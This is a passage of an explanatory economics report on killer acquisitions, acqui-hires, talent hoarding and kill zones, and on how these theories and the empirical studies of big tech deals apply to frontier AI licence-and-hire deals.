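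Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues (2024) examined drug-industry deals individually in *Ex-post evaluation*, a study for the European Commission. They started with 6,315 deals from 2014 to 2018 and had enough information to analyse about half. In 240 of them, the companies had closely competing projects, and in 89 of those (37%) a project stopped afterwards with no clear technical or safety reason. The 89 deals can't all be counted as killer acquisitions, because when the researchers looked closely at a selection of them, public information was rarely enough to establish the motive. They concluded that regulators would need the companies' internal documents, and suggested a register to alert authorities to such deals.

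Only about 17 of the 89 deals were mergers or acquisitions. Most of the others were licences and research agreements, although it was often unclear how much control these gave the partner. A company may be able to end a rival's project without buying the rival. This matters for AI because so many of the large deals there are licences.

Even a real killer acquisition might encourage people to start companies, because the founders in the worked example can sell a company worth 10 for as much as 50. But the premium goes only to startups that threaten an incumbent, so it may encourage imitating existing products more than developing new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues do not determine the overall effect on society, but they doubt that killer acquisitions are the best way to encourage innovation.

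### When the buyer drops its own project

A purchase can also end the buyer's project instead of the startup's. The economists Cristina Caffarra, Gregory Crawford and Tommaso Valletti, in the same CPI Antitrust Chronicle collection, call this a reverse killer acquisition. A large company wants to enter a new market and could build its own product, but it buys a startup that already has one and abandons its own effort. Customers then have one fewer competing product to choose from than if the company had built its own.

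The worked example covers this case if the two companies swap places. The startup has the finished product, which earns 100 alone or 50 against competition. The large company could spend 30 to build a rival product that would earn 40, a gain of 10. If it buys the startup instead, it earns the 100 and no longer has a reason to build. It would pay up to 90 for the startup, which would be worth only 50 if the two competed.

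Caffarra and colleagues think this is much more common in technology than the original kind, and a review of big tech purchases in the same collection reached a similar view. Caffarra and colleagues give the example of PayPal, which was intent on offering in-store payments to small merchants when it bought iZettle, which already offered them. The CMA investigated whether the deal would end PayPal's own plans, and eventually cleared it.

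This kind of harm is difficult to prove because the buyer can always say that it would never have built the product, or would have built it badly. Internal documents comparing the cost of building with the cost of buying are probably the best evidence. There is also a risk of suspecting every purchase by a rich company, since it could in principle build almost anything.

### How far the model applies to frontier AI

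Frontier AI meets the model's first condition, overlap, quite easily. General-purpose models compete with one another across many uses, so a startup that trains a good one could threaten every company that sells one. But a general-purpose model also gives the buyer more ways to use what it has bought. Limarzi and Phillips argue that technology companies often gain more by adding a startup's invention to their own products than by shelving it. A drug company has fewer options because its patents and research are closely tied to a particular drug.

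The condition of weak competition holds better for AI chips, where Nvidia is dominant, than for AI models. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all develop their own models. If one of them bought a startup to shelve its model, it would pay the whole cost but share the benefit of reduced competition with the other three.

Frontier models are expensive to develop, but the economic model also requires that the startup could have afforded to finish its product. If Character.AI could not have paid for further training, it was like the startup facing a cost above 40, and Google did not need a deal to stop it from building frontier models. Big tech companies also own data centres, so they can often finish a model more cheaply than a startup can, which makes them more likely to continue the work after a purchase.

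A killer acquisition also has to keep the product off the market. A drug patent does this even if every scientist leaves. *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe, 2025) reports that most startups bought by big technology companies hold no patents. AI engineers can also take much of what they know to a new employer. If there were an even chance that the staff in the worked example would leave and rebuild the product elsewhere, the most the incumbent would pay would fall from 50 to 25. That is still more than the startup is worth, but the incumbent might have to buy the same people out again a year later. It therefore needs to keep the staff as well as the product, which may be one attraction of deals that consist mainly of hiring.

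The pace of AI development also weakens the case for buying a rival to shut its product down. A drug company can expect several years of protected profits, while a newer AI model may overtake an older one within months. AI companies do have longer-lasting advantages to defend, such as their customers and their place in other people's software. But it is difficult to tell which startups threaten those advantages, so a buyer that wanted to eliminate future rivals would often choose the wrong ones. Limarzi and Phillips point out that Android was a little-known software company before Google bought it, and that Instagram began as a photo-sharing app.

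Researchers have difficulty identifying killer acquisitions in AI because no database records the stages of an AI project, and a company can absorb a model into another product or rename it without announcing that anything has ended. The small number of proven cases is therefore weak evidence that such acquisitions are rare.

Of the large deals so far, Nvidia's with Groq comes closest to meeting the conditions. But Nvidia went on to sell a Groq product, so the deal looks more like the case in which the incumbent buys the startup and finishes its product. It could also be a reverse killer acquisition, since Nvidia had the money and engineers to design a similar chip itself. Its internal documents might show whether it had planned to.

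## What happened to innovation after big tech bought startups?

Economists have examined hundreds of big tech's startup purchases, nearly all from before the current AI boom. Because software projects are hard to track, researchers look at whether the startup's product stayed on sale, whether its inventors kept filing patents, and whether investors kept funding similar companies. Buyers discontinued about half or more of the products. Startups in general filed fewer patents after they were bought, although other companies made more use of the patents that big tech's targets already had. Researchers disagree about whether the purchases discourage people from founding new companies.

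In 2021 the FTC published a study of deals that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook (now Meta) and Microsoft made between 2010 and 2019 without having to notify the US agencies. *Being acquired and innovation* (Alezra and Berquier, 2024) cites the FTC for an average of 70 to 100 purchases a year by the five companies. *Big Tech Acquisitions and Innovation* (de Barsy and Gautier, 2024) cites an estimate that more than 97% of technology acquisitions were never scrutinized. By early 2024 authorities had blocked only one purchase by these five companies, Facebook's of the image library Giphy. Because the studies describe a period when big tech could buy almost any startup it wanted, they are a poor guide to what founders and investors would do under stricter rules.

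### Most of the products disappear

Gautier and Lamesch looked at 175 purchases that the same five companies made from 2015 to 2017. In 60% of cases, the buyer stopped supplying, maintaining or upgrading the startup's product under its original name. Affeldt and Kesler found that big tech discontinued about half of the mobile apps it bought. Eisfeld found a similar figure, 57%, for acquired startups in the software industry, so big tech may not be unusual in discontinuing products.

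These rates are roughly ten times the share of drug-industry deals that Cunningham and colleagues counted as killer acquisitions. But closing an app doesn't necessarily make a deal a killer acquisition, because the buyer may have moved the app's features into another product or wanted only the engineers. Either way, customers usually lose an independent product, especially when the startup is small.

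Affeldt and Kesler also found that after big tech bought an app, competing apps received fewer updates and fewer new ones appeared, because developers moved to areas where they would not have to compete with the new owner. This harm could occur even if the buyer improved the app.

### Do the inventions survive?

Patent applicants have to cite the earlier patents their inventions build on, so economists count citations to estimate how much other people use an invention. Ederer and colleagues did the largest study of this kind for technology companies. They compiled 1,190 startup purchases by eight buyers: the five companies in the FTC study and the hardware makers Cisco, Intel and Qualcomm. Only about a third of the startups had any patents.

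| Buyer | Startups bought | Share with a patent | Median price without patents | Median price with patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 103 | 23% | $86 million | $300 million |
| Apple | 126 | 36% | $30 million | $239 million |
| Cisco | 222 | 35% | $126 million | $282 million |
| Facebook | 102 | 17% | $40 million | $300 million |
| Google | 260 | 24% | $61 million | $500 million |
| Intel | 97 | 57% | $163 million | $250 million |
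| Microsoft | 236 | 31% | $128 million | $200 million |
| Qualcomm | 44 | 70% | $26 million | $190 million |

Most buyers of startups with patents evidently did not bury the technology. After a purchase, the startup's patents gained about 1.1 citations a year relative to others in their field, where the average patent received 0.8 a year. Most of the gain came from companies other than the buyer. The gain falls to 0.43 when the researchers count all the patents on one invention together.

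The citation gain was smaller where more of the startup's employees stayed with the buyer. On average, only about 45% were still there after three years. Ederer and colleagues suggest that the people who left took their knowledge to other companies, which then built on it. If so, part of the benefit came from employees leaving the buyer.

It is less clear that the purchases caused the extra citations. Big companies may be good at spotting patents that are about to become important, and those patents would have gained citations under any owner. An invention also becomes more visible once Google or Apple owns it. Ederer and colleagues favour a causal explanation because of when the increase occurred, but accept that a sceptic could treat their estimates as merely descriptive.

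The researchers also looked at whole fields of technology. They divided US patents in physics and electricity into 1,289 narrow fields and found 303 in which one of the eight companies had bought a startup with patents. Patenting in these fields was already growing quickly before the first purchase, so they paired 275 of them with similar fields where no purchase had occurred. Patenting then grew faster than in the paired fields only where more purchases followed the first. A single purchase brought no significant change, and there was no further gain after the last purchase in a field.

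The simplest explanation is that buyers choose startups in fields where invention is already speeding up and stop buying when it slows. Inventors may also work harder in a field while they expect more purchases there. Neither explanation implies that a particular deal made anyone more inventive. The eight companies' combined share of a field's patents also rose with each further purchase, so ownership became more concentrated even in the growing fields.

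### Signs that buyers lose interest

De Barsy and Gautier separated the buyer's own citations from everyone else's and followed both for three years after the deal. They started with 859 purchases by the same five big tech companies, and 252 of those purchases involved a startup with patents. Their main analysis covers 541 patents from 80 startups.

The buyer's citations to the startups' patents rose at first, to more than 50% above their level at the time of purchase, and began to fall after about 18 months. Other companies' citations to the same patents kept rising for about two and a half years, so outsiders still saw something to develop. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that the buyer's citations fell because the technology needed little more work.

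De Barsy and Gautier then divided the patents by whether the buyer was already strong in the field, meaning it held at least 1% of that year's US patents in it. The early rise came mainly from fields where the buyer was not strong, and the later decline mainly from fields where it was. They suggest that big tech develops what it buys in new areas but may shelve technology that competes with its own, as some drug companies seem to have done.

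The evidence for shelving is much weaker here than for drugs. A company with 1% of the patents in a field is not necessarily threatened by a startup in it, and the differences between the two groups in any single quarter were not statistically significant. However, the researchers could include only patents that the buyer cited at least once. The sample would therefore leave out any technology the buyer never touched, so it may miss the clearest cases of shelving.

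### Do the inventors keep inventing?

Citations to a startup's old patents don't measure whether its team goes on to invent anything new. Berger, Calligaris and colleagues (2025) studied this for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in *Acquisitions and their effect on start-up innovation*, using data from 60 countries between 2001 and 2021 that include buyers of all kinds. The acquired startups had been highly innovative beforehand, and often worked on technology close to the buyer's. They patented less afterwards, and the buyers did not patent more to make up for it.

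Alezra and Berquier, who also included buyers in every industry, estimated that a startup's patents fell by 27.2% after it was bought, or 23.4% after allowing for startups that closed. They found that being bought made a startup 8.6 percentage points more likely to close. But they probably overcounted closures, because when they had no closing date for a purchased startup, they assumed it had closed on the day of the deal unless its patents showed otherwise.

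Both studies must account for the possibility that a startup's engineers may file their next patent in the buyer's name. Berger and colleagues checked for this by counting the buyer's patents too. This should work well when the buyer is a medium-sized company, but a team's three patents a year would be hard to detect among the thousands a larger company files. The result is therefore better evidence about acquisitions in general than about acquisitions by big tech.

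Other studies found that patenting rose after some deals. Doan and Mariuzzo studied mergers in cloud computing, where big tech is prominent, and found that companies filed 40% more patents one year after a merger and 60% more after three years. Gugler and colleagues studied big tech's acquisitions across technology fields and found that patenting fell after deals made before 2010 but rose after later ones. Both effects were largest for Microsoft. Averages across all buyers and years can obscure these differences.

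The think tank ITIF makes a broader case for acquisitions in *Private Target M&As Heightened Expected Innovation Outcomes Versus Public Targets* (2026), which summarises a study of 1,153 matched pairs of deals. Patent counts did 15.3% better after the purchase of a private company than after the purchase of a listed one. ITIF suggests that this may count against the idea of killer acquisitions. However, the study compares the two kinds of purchase only with each other, so patenting could have fallen after both, but by less when the target was private.

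The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Other companies can make more use of a startup's existing inventions while its team produces fewer new ones, especially if the team has split up. A drop in patents also does not mean that the buyer intended one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Slack Acquisitions* interprets the OECD result as a sign that large companies often absorb a startup's technology and then underuse it, without having planned to eliminate it. That seems plausible for a buyer that makes dozens of purchases a year. It would also make the loss harder to prevent, because an investigator looking for a plan to remove a rival would find none.

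### Does the prospect of a sale attract new startups?

Acquisitions could matter more through their effect on whether people start new companies than through their effect on the companies bought. The traditional view is that the hope of a sale encourages people to start companies, which economists call "entry for buyout". In a 2020 Silicon Valley Bank survey, 58% of US entrepreneurs expected their company to end in a sale.

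Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales (2020) argue in *Kill Zone* that this reasoning can fail for platforms such as social networks, which become more useful as more people join. A new platform depends on enthusiasts who try it early, and learning to use it takes time. If they expect the incumbent to buy it, they can skip that effort, because they will get its best features anyway after the merger. Ordinary users follow the enthusiasts, so the new platform ends up with far fewer customers than its quality would justify.

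This lowers the price that founders can get. In the earlier worked example, the incumbent would pay up to 50 for a startup worth 10. Both figures assume that customers would switch. If most of them wait for the merger, the startup is worth less alone and the incumbent has less to fear from it. Once the likely price falls below the cost of building the product, investors stay away. In a revised version of the paper, Kamepalli and colleagues replace the enthusiasts with software developers, who are reluctant to design apps for a platform that may soon be absorbed.

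A founder could escape the problem by promising never to sell, but few would believe it, since selling is usually the most profitable choice. A ban on such mergers would make the promise credible. However, Kamepalli and colleagues do not recommend a complete ban, because customers can benefit when two networks combine. They prefer rules that make platforms work with one another, so that a new platform does not have to build a network from nothing.

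Kamepalli and colleagues looked at venture funding after major purchases by Facebook and Google. In the three years after a purchase, investment in similar startups fell by more than 40% and the number of funding deals fell by more than 20%. After other purchases in the software industry, investment in similar startups rose by more than 40%. The sample was only nine apps, according to Chicago Booth's *How Tech Giants Create Kill Zones*, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

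Koski and colleagues tested the idea on far more data, covering 744 product categories in the US and the EU. In the five years after big tech's first purchase in a category, the entry rate of new firms fell by more than 20% in both places, relative to similar categories. Over the same period, venture funding in the EU fell by 56% relative to similar categories.

These figures may overstate the effect. The US categories in which big tech bought startups had been unusually popular with investors, and their lead over other categories was already shrinking between the third and second years before the purchase. Some of the later fall could therefore be due to investors losing interest for other reasons. To reduce this problem, Koski and colleagues matched these categories with others by industry and recent growth, and judged that the two groups followed similar trends before the deals. Gugler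 and colleagues also found that venture funding fell after big tech's purchases, which makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of one dataset.

### Why other researchers find more funding

Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions*. They studied 2,023 US startups that companies of all kinds bought between 2014 and 2016. They grouped each startup with a few companies that had similarly worded business descriptions, then compared these groups with groups around startups that had stayed independent. Average venture investment tripled in the groups around purchased startups, and the chance that a new company would raise money there rose by almost 7%. The researchers think a purchase signals to investors that a line of business is promising.

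The tripling is less dramatic than it sounds. The typical group around a purchased startup had attracted only about $4 million before the deal, and the median funding round in the data was $7.25 million, so one extra round could make a large difference. The researchers also left out the earliest funding rounds, so their result is about whether young companies can grow and provides little evidence on whether people start them.

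They found no statistically significant difference between big tech and other buyers. This is weak evidence that big tech's purchases are harmless, because big tech made only 1.42% of technology acquisitions between 2010 and 2020 and the sample probably contains few of its deals. (Jin once worked full-time at Amazon, and both Jin and Wagman have consulted for companies in the study. Both have also worked full-time at the FTC.)

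The measured effect also depends on how long researchers track it. ITIF's *Big Tech Acquisition of Tech Start-Ups Encourages Greater Venture Capital Activity* (2023) reports that venture deals worldwide rose by 4.7% to 7.0% in each of the first three quarters after big tech bought a startup in the same segment. Prado and Bauer found that this kind of boost fades after several quarters. A brief rise is compatible with the decline that Koski and colleagues measured over five years.

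Jin and colleagues followed their groups for six years, so timing cannot explain their result, but the breadth of the market might. After a purchase, investors could move money towards the few companies most like the startup, while the wider category loses funding. The type of buyer probably matters too, since the kill-zone theory applies to platforms with strong networks, and most buyers in the larger sample were not such platforms. On present evidence, a kill zone probably existed around Google and Facebook in the 2010s, but it would be a mistake to assume one around every large technology company.

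Stricter rules on acquisitions could also discourage new startups. Eisfeld modelled the market for business software and estimated that a ban on all startup acquisitions would reduce the number of new entrants by 8% to 20%. Blocking only the purchases that strengthen a dominant company might increase that number. Eisfeld also found that the chance of being bought makes new startups less diverse, even if it brings more of them into the market. Other economists have reached similar conclusions about what startups choose to build. A founder who hopes to sell to Google, for example, has a reason to work on something Google wants.

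In *The Effects of Startup Acquisitions on Innovation and Economic Growth*, Roldan-Blanco, Schmitz and Fons-Rosen (2026) try to add up these effects using a model of the whole economy. Banning only killer acquisitions brings almost no benefit in the model. The best policy is a tax heavy enough to prevent more than half of all startup acquisitions, but it raises welfare by only as much as a 0.48% increase in consumption would. These figures depend on many assumptions about how companies innovate, but they suggest that looking only for buyers who shelve products would miss most of the harm.

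### What the studies miss about AI

There still seems to be no statistical study of what happens to AI startups in particular after big tech buys them. Koski and colleagues mention the recent AI deals in their January 2026 paper, but their data end in 2021.

The usual methods would also miss many of the largest deals. De Barsy and Gautier leave out licences and minority investments, and Jin and colleagues count only purchases of majority control. Under either rule, Inflection and Character.AI would count as independent. A researcher might then compare acquired startups with a group that includes these two. Since both stopped trying to build frontier models, including them would make real acquisitions look better.

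Patents are a poor measure of progress in AI. Startups often prefer to keep an invention secret, or decide that a patent costs too much. The US patent office takes about 32 months to grant one, and by then an AI model may be several generations out of date. De Barsy and Gautier needed three years of data after each deal, then waited five more years for nearly all the relevant patents to be granted. A study with the same design could not cover Microsoft's deal with Inflection until 2032.

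AI researchers also spread ideas by publishing papers, releasing models that anyone can download, and changing jobs. If a buyer told a startup's researchers to stop publishing, patent data would not show it. A team might also do its best work after joining a company with more computing power and never patent it. Records of papers and model releases would be more informative, but they would still miss work that a company keeps private.

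The kill-zone theory probably fits chatbots less well than AI services on which developers build their own products. People can use a chatbot without persuading their friends to join, and many can switch to another in minutes, so early users have little reason to avoid one that a larger company might buy. But a developer who expects a small AI platform to be absorbed may decide not to write software for it.

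Licence-and-hire deals could discourage investors for a different reason. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, argues that if big tech can take a startup's team without buying the company, venture funds will lose the very large returns they depend on and less money will reach new AI companies. The evidence from deals so far is mixed. Inflection's investors reportedly made little profit, but Groq's did very well. No published figures yet show whether funding fell in the areas where these deals took place.

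Even a minority stake may affect what a startup does. *Corporate venture capital and start-up innovation in the digital age* (Berger, Calligaris and colleagues, 2026) covers 240 companies that invest in startups and more than 44,000 startups worldwide. After their first investment from such a company, startups became less innovative relative to a comparison group. The investors tended to choose startups with many patents, so some of the decline may be a return to normal after an unusually productive period.

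## Can hiring a whole team harm competition when no product is removed?

An acqui-hire can harm competition even if, as companies often say in its defence, the buyer wanted the people and the startup's product did not compete with its own. The buyer may be hoarding talent to keep it from a rival. The deal may also give the buyer monopsony power, which is the ability to hold down pay because workers have few other places to use their skills. Economists have shown in theory how each could happen, but what is known about AI only partly fits their models.

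### Hiring a team to keep it from a rival

In *Startup Acquisitions*, Benkert, Letina and Liu (2025) model two rival companies and a startup in an unrelated market. The startup has no product that competes with theirs, so either company would buy it only for its staff. A company can learn whether the team is a good match for it only by getting to know the startup. The rivals discover the startup at different times, so one can bid before the other.

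Suppose company A finds the startup before company B does. The table shows what each would earn, before counting the price of the startup.

| Outcome | Company A | Company B | Startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody buys the startup | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| A buys it and is a poor match | 11 | 9 | None |
| A buys it and is a good match | 14 | 6 | None |
| B buys it and is a good match | 6 | 14 | None |

The startup earns 2 on its own, so its founder will sell for 2. If A is a good match, it pays 2 to gain 4, so it always buys. If A is a poor match, it pays 2 to gain 1, which looks like a mistake.

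But A also has to consider what B will do. If A buys, it is left with 9. If A waits, B will buy the startup only if B is a good match, in which case A earns 6. Otherwise A earns 10. If *p* is the chance that B is a good match, A can expect 10 − 4*p* from waiting, so buying is better when *p* is more than one quarter.

If the chance is one half, for example, A expects to earn only 8 if it waits, so it buys a team it has little use for. The staff earned 2 for the startup and now add 1 to A's earnings, when they might have added 4 to B's.

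A company that bought a patent for the same reason could undo the waste by licensing the patent to B for a fee. A company that hired a team can't sell the people, so it can only try to stop them from leaving. Benkert and colleagues find that hoarding is more likely if the startup also has useful technology, because the buyer can recover part of the price by selling the technology to its rival while keeping the staff.

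Facebook's 2010 purchase of Drop.io, a popular file-sharing service, shows how hard it is to recognise talent hoarding. Facebook promptly closed the service and gave its chief executive, Sam Lessin, a new job. Facebook may have wanted only to employ Lessin, or also to keep other companies from hiring him, and it would have acted the same way in either case.

### When hoarding is less likely

Hoarding depends heavily on one company getting to the startup before its rival. If both bid at once, a good match can often outbid a poor one, but in the example they would tie. A poor match would pay up to 5, because it earns 11 if it wins and 6 if it loses. A good match would also pay up to 5, because it earns 14 if it wins and 9 if it loses. If it earned 15 from winning, it would pay up to 6 and win. Benkert and colleagues expect the good match to win where companies sell near-identical products.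 A poor match is more likely to win where each company has many loyal customers.

Hoarding is also less attractive when the founder can bargain for more than the minimum price. If the founder receives half of the joint gain from a deal, A hoards only when *p* exceeds one third, and that threshold rises to one half if the founder receives all of it. With different earnings, a founder with enough bargaining power could make hoarding unprofitable altogether.

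Hoarding disappears when there are very many competitors, because each has little to lose if one of the others improves. But adding a third company to a market of two can make hoarding more common, because one more company might be a good match. A dominant company facing a challenger has the strongest motive to hoard, because it has more business to lose.

A company can also hoard talent more cheaply by taking a minority stake that lets it block a sale to its rival. This wastes less than a full purchase because the startup keeps running, but companies in the model do it more often.

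### Why a ban could hurt customers

Benkert and colleagues assume that either kind of purchase makes the buyer more efficient, and that customers get some of the benefit. But customers lose the startup's product. Suppose the companies' products are together worth 23 to customers if nobody buys the startup, 26 if a good match buys it and 21 if a poor match does. An authority would ideally block only the poor matches, but it can't tell which those are. The effect of banning every purchase depends on how common good matches are.

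| Chance that a company is a good match | Who buys | Effect of a ban on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | Good matches only | Harmful |
| 25% to 40% | Good and poor matches | Helpful |
| Above 40% | Good and poor matches | Harmful |

When good matches are rare, a company that is a poor match for a team will not hoard it, because its rival is unlikely to be a good match either. A ban would then stop only useful purchases. When good matches are common, the useful purchases outweigh the wasteful ones. A ban helps only between these two cases, and an authority is unlikely to know how common good matches are that precisely.

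The choice is easier if customers value the startup's product very highly, because every acquisition then harms them. A product can be worth a lot to its users even if it makes no money. Snap, for example, closed its mapping app Zenly, which had more than 15 million daily users, because it was unlikely to make much profit. Benkert and colleagues think the balance of benefits and harms from acqui-hires is still an open question, and they do not conclude that authorities should generally be stricter with them.

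### Buying the other employer

*Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, 2024) argues that a company buys a startup for its engineers because the startup is the main other bidder for them, so buying it ends the bidding. This would explain why the company pays the startup's investors instead of offering the engineers more. The paper finds the usual explanation, that the company wants a complete team, inadequate because companies regularly hire whole teams without buying their employers, and buyers break up more than 20% of the teams they acquire.

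Suppose an engineer's work is worth 10 to the startup and would be worth 15 to a large company. The engineer enjoys working at the startup, perhaps for its independence or its mission, and values this as much as 3 in extra pay. (Such feelings can be strong. WhatsApp's founders gave up hundreds of millions of dollars when they left Facebook, which had bought WhatsApp, after disagreeing over privacy.) Without competition for the engineer, either company could pay as little as 4.

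| What the large company does | Engineer's pay | Pay plus enjoyment | Price of the startup | Large company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays away | 4 | 7 | None | None |
| Hires the engineer directly | 13 | 13 | None | 2 |
| Buys the startup | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

To hire the engineer directly, the large company has to pay 13, because the startup could offer up to 10 in pay as well as the enjoyment worth 3. But the startup's owners make only 6 from the engineer's work if nobody else is bidding, so they will sell for 6. The large company then pays the engineer 4, for a total cost of 10. The engineer ends up worse off than if the large company had never shown interest.

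Such a purchase can also put people in the wrong job. If the engineer would produce only 12 for the large company, the startup would win a bidding war by paying 9. The large company can still buy the startup for 6, pay the engineer 4 and gain 2. Output rises by 2, but the engineer loses enjoyment worth 3.

The threat of a bidding war can make the purchase cheaper still. Suppose the engineer has no attachment to the startup, and produces 10 there but only 8 at the large company. If the owners refuse to sell and the large company tries to poach the engineer, the startup has to pay 8 to keep the engineer and makes only 2. The owners would therefore accept 2 for the startup. The large company pays the owners 2 and the engineer 4, so it gains 2 even though the engineer produces less there than at the startup.

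In this model, owning shares in the startup protects employees only if the shares let them veto the sale. A founder with a large stake can gain from a deal that leaves the rest of the staff worse off.

### When the buyer hires the staff directly

In the example, the engineer gets the highest pay when the large company hires directly, because the startup bids to keep its employee. Licence-and-hire deals involve direct hiring, but the startup usually doesn't bid, because the buyer pays the startup too, as Microsoft paid Inflection. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Acquihires* (2025), Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke argue that payments to investors can remove the workers' main alternative employer, just as buying the startup does. Owners who receive 6 for letting the engineer go have no reason to offer the engineer 10 to stay.

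These payments can also have an innocent purpose. Microsoft, for example, said it wanted to protect its new employees from lawsuits. The size of a payment does not show how much of it was for technology and how much was for the startup not competing to keep its staff.

Direct hiring can also leave some employees badly paid when a team can't work without all its members. Bar-Isaac and colleagues consider a startup with two employees who can produce nothing without each other. The large company makes a generous offer to the employee less attached to the startup. The other then has no reason to stay and moves for the minimum wage. In practice, a buyer might spend most of its money on a founder whose departure would persuade everyone else to leave.

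Hoarding works in much the same way whether the buyer acquires the startup or only hires from it, because the rival loses the chance to hire the team. Customers may lose less when the buyer only hires, if the startup keeps its product going, as Character.AI has done.

### How long does the buyer keep the staff?

Neither form of harm can last long if the staff soon leave. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used US Census data to follow about 230,000 employees of 3,700 high-tech startups acquired between 1990 and 2011. Kim compared them with regular hires of similar age, sex and earnings who joined the same buyers in the year of the acquisition. In the first year after the deal, 34% of the acquired staff left, compared with 12% of the regular hires. The gap then narrowed, and over three years the acquired staff were about 15% more likely to leave.

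The data do not distinguish resignations from dismissals, so some of those who left may have been dismissed. But Kim counted only people who had worked for the buyer for at least two quarters, and those who left were not noticeably more likely than other leavers to become unemployed.

The most valuable people seem especially hard to keep. *Acquired employees versus hired employees* (Ng and Stuart, 2022) made a similar comparison using more than 30 million résumés and found the largest gaps in retention among senior staff and people with advanced degrees. According to Bar-Isaac and colleagues, Ng and Stuart's figures show that acquired employees stayed for an average of 1.75 years, compared with 3.1 years for similar people hired directly. In Kim's data, the highest-paid acquired staff became especially likely to leave only from the second year, possibly because they were waiting to receive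 shares.

Kim's explanation is that most employees have no say in the sale of their startup and may end up at a company they would not have chosen. To test this, Kim looked at whether each company's former employees tended to move to young companies or old ones. Acquired staff left more often when their startup's former employees had been more likely to move to young companies than the buyer's former employees had. Ordinary hires, who had chosen their new employer, showed no such pattern.

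If Kim (2024) is right, these figures probably overstate turnover after the big AI deals. Kim's *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* found that the turnover gap between acquired staff and ordinary hires was smaller where the founders stayed together, and also where the buyer kept the startup as a separate unit. In a licence-and-hire deal, the founders usually move with the team, and each employee can refuse the job offer.

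High turnover makes a buyer less likely to control a team for many years, and it can produce new competitors. Kim (2022) found in *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship* that an acquisition makes a startup's employees substantially more likely to found their own companies. But a buyer that hoards talent may not need to keep a team for long. AI companies release new models every few months, so a rival that misses out on a team for 1.75 years could fall far behind.

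Turnover figures are compatible with both the hoarding and monopsony models, so they can't show which one applies. Bar-Isaac and colleagues suggest that people who loved startup life leave to join another startup. Benkert and colleagues predict that hoarding can lead to more layoffs in a downturn, when a company has less reason to fear that its rival will want the team. They think this may have contributed to the technology layoffs of 2022, and Lessin has said something similar. However, those layoffs also followed a hiring boom during the pandemic and a rise in interest rates, which may be enough to explain them.

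### Do the models fit AI?

Both models assume that only a few employers can make full use of a specialist's skills. *Acquihires in the Technology Sector* (Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues, 2025), drawing on several official reports, shows that competition authorities disagree about whether this is true of AI. The FTC's staff consider the skills needed for large AI models rare and hard to learn outside the biggest developers, and Portugal's authority has also warned of scarcity. The European Commission calls the market for AI talent dynamic. Japan's Fair Trade Commission found that the talent was not concentrated in a few companies, and that some employees had left large companies for startups.

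Even one alternative employer can give specialists bargaining power. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to move to Microsoft. In a presentation of *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, Nocke, Bar-Isaac and Johnson (2025) point out that this one alternative gave the employees enough leverage to reverse his dismissal. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe once tried to limit such alternatives by agreeing not to poach one another's employees, and later paid $415 million over it.

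The hoarding model fits the biggest AI deals poorly, because they involved well-known teams. Google's rivals already knew of Noam Shazeer. Anthropic and Amazon both held talks with Decart in 2026, and the press covered the talks. The model is more plausible for small purchases that attract little attention, and these are much more common. Of the unreported big tech deals that the FTC studied for 2010 to 2019, about 65% cost less than $25 million, and more than half involved startups with fewer than ten employees.

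Caminade and colleagues doubt that AI companies would be poor matches for the teams they hire, because the pressure to innovate is so strong. That pressure is a good reason to think few of the engineers sit idle. But hoarding requires only that engineers be worth more to another company, even if they are busy and useful where they are. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in AI. If most AI developers could make good use of almost any strong team, they would have more reason to hoard, but fewer of their deals would be wasteful.

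The monopsony model's main prediction, low pay, is plainly wrong for the most sought-after people. In the 2025 Windsurf deal, about 40 people shared roughly $1.2 billion, an average of $30 million each, although some of this was probably for shares they already owned. The economist Luis Garicano, whom Caminade and colleagues cite, doubts that these deals hold down such people's pay, because so many employers will pay them very high wages. In the example, a buyer would have to offer them far more than 4, whether or not it removes the startup from the bidding.

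Very high pay does not rule out monopsony power, since the same people might have earned even more if their startup had fought to keep them. But for the best-known researchers, that loss is probably small compared with their pay. Bar-Isaac and colleagues say that competition from other buyers would weaken the motive they describe.

The model is more accurate about who gets the money. It predicts large payments to investors, and Windsurf's investors received about as much as the people Google hired. In the model, founders can also gain while other employees lose, and Windsurf staff who had joined in the previous year got nothing from the deal. Groq is a counterexample, because Nvidia paid even the newest employees it hired.

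Bar-Isaac and colleagues also predict that a company will hire directly when it wants only a few of a startup's employees, to avoid paying for people it can't use. With the numbers in the example, buying a startup is cheaper only if the large company can use more than two thirds of the staff. Google's deals fit this prediction, since it took about a quarter of Character.AI's staff and a sixth of Windsurf's. Nvidia's deal with Groq does not, because Nvidia took about 90% of the staff without buying the company. Nvidia may have wanted to avoid merger review, which the model leaves out.

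These deals are most likely to hold down the pay of ordinary engineers, because these engineers have fewer offers than a famous founder and little say in whether the deal happens. Some of them may still benefit. Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?*, an interview with Toby Stuart, argues that the prospect of an acqui-hire encourages people to join startups, since it can bring them a payout even if the product never reaches the market. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to compare ordinary engineers' pay after these deals with the pay of similar engineers at startups that stayed independent.

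## Have these deals concentrated frontier AI capability and talent?

By most measures a few companies dominate frontier AI, but these deals explain little of that dominance. The two strongest developers are Anthropic and OpenAI, which no company has bought, and the big tech companies that made the best-known deals mostly trail them. The cost of computing power is a better explanation. Deals may still have removed startups that could have become serious rivals, and several US senators warned in February 2026 that licence-and-hire deals would "accelerate consolidation of the AI sector" (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face could also give one company control over how open models reach their users.

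### How concentrated is frontier AI?

The answer depends on what is counted: the best models, computing power, revenue, researchers, or the routes by which models reach customers.

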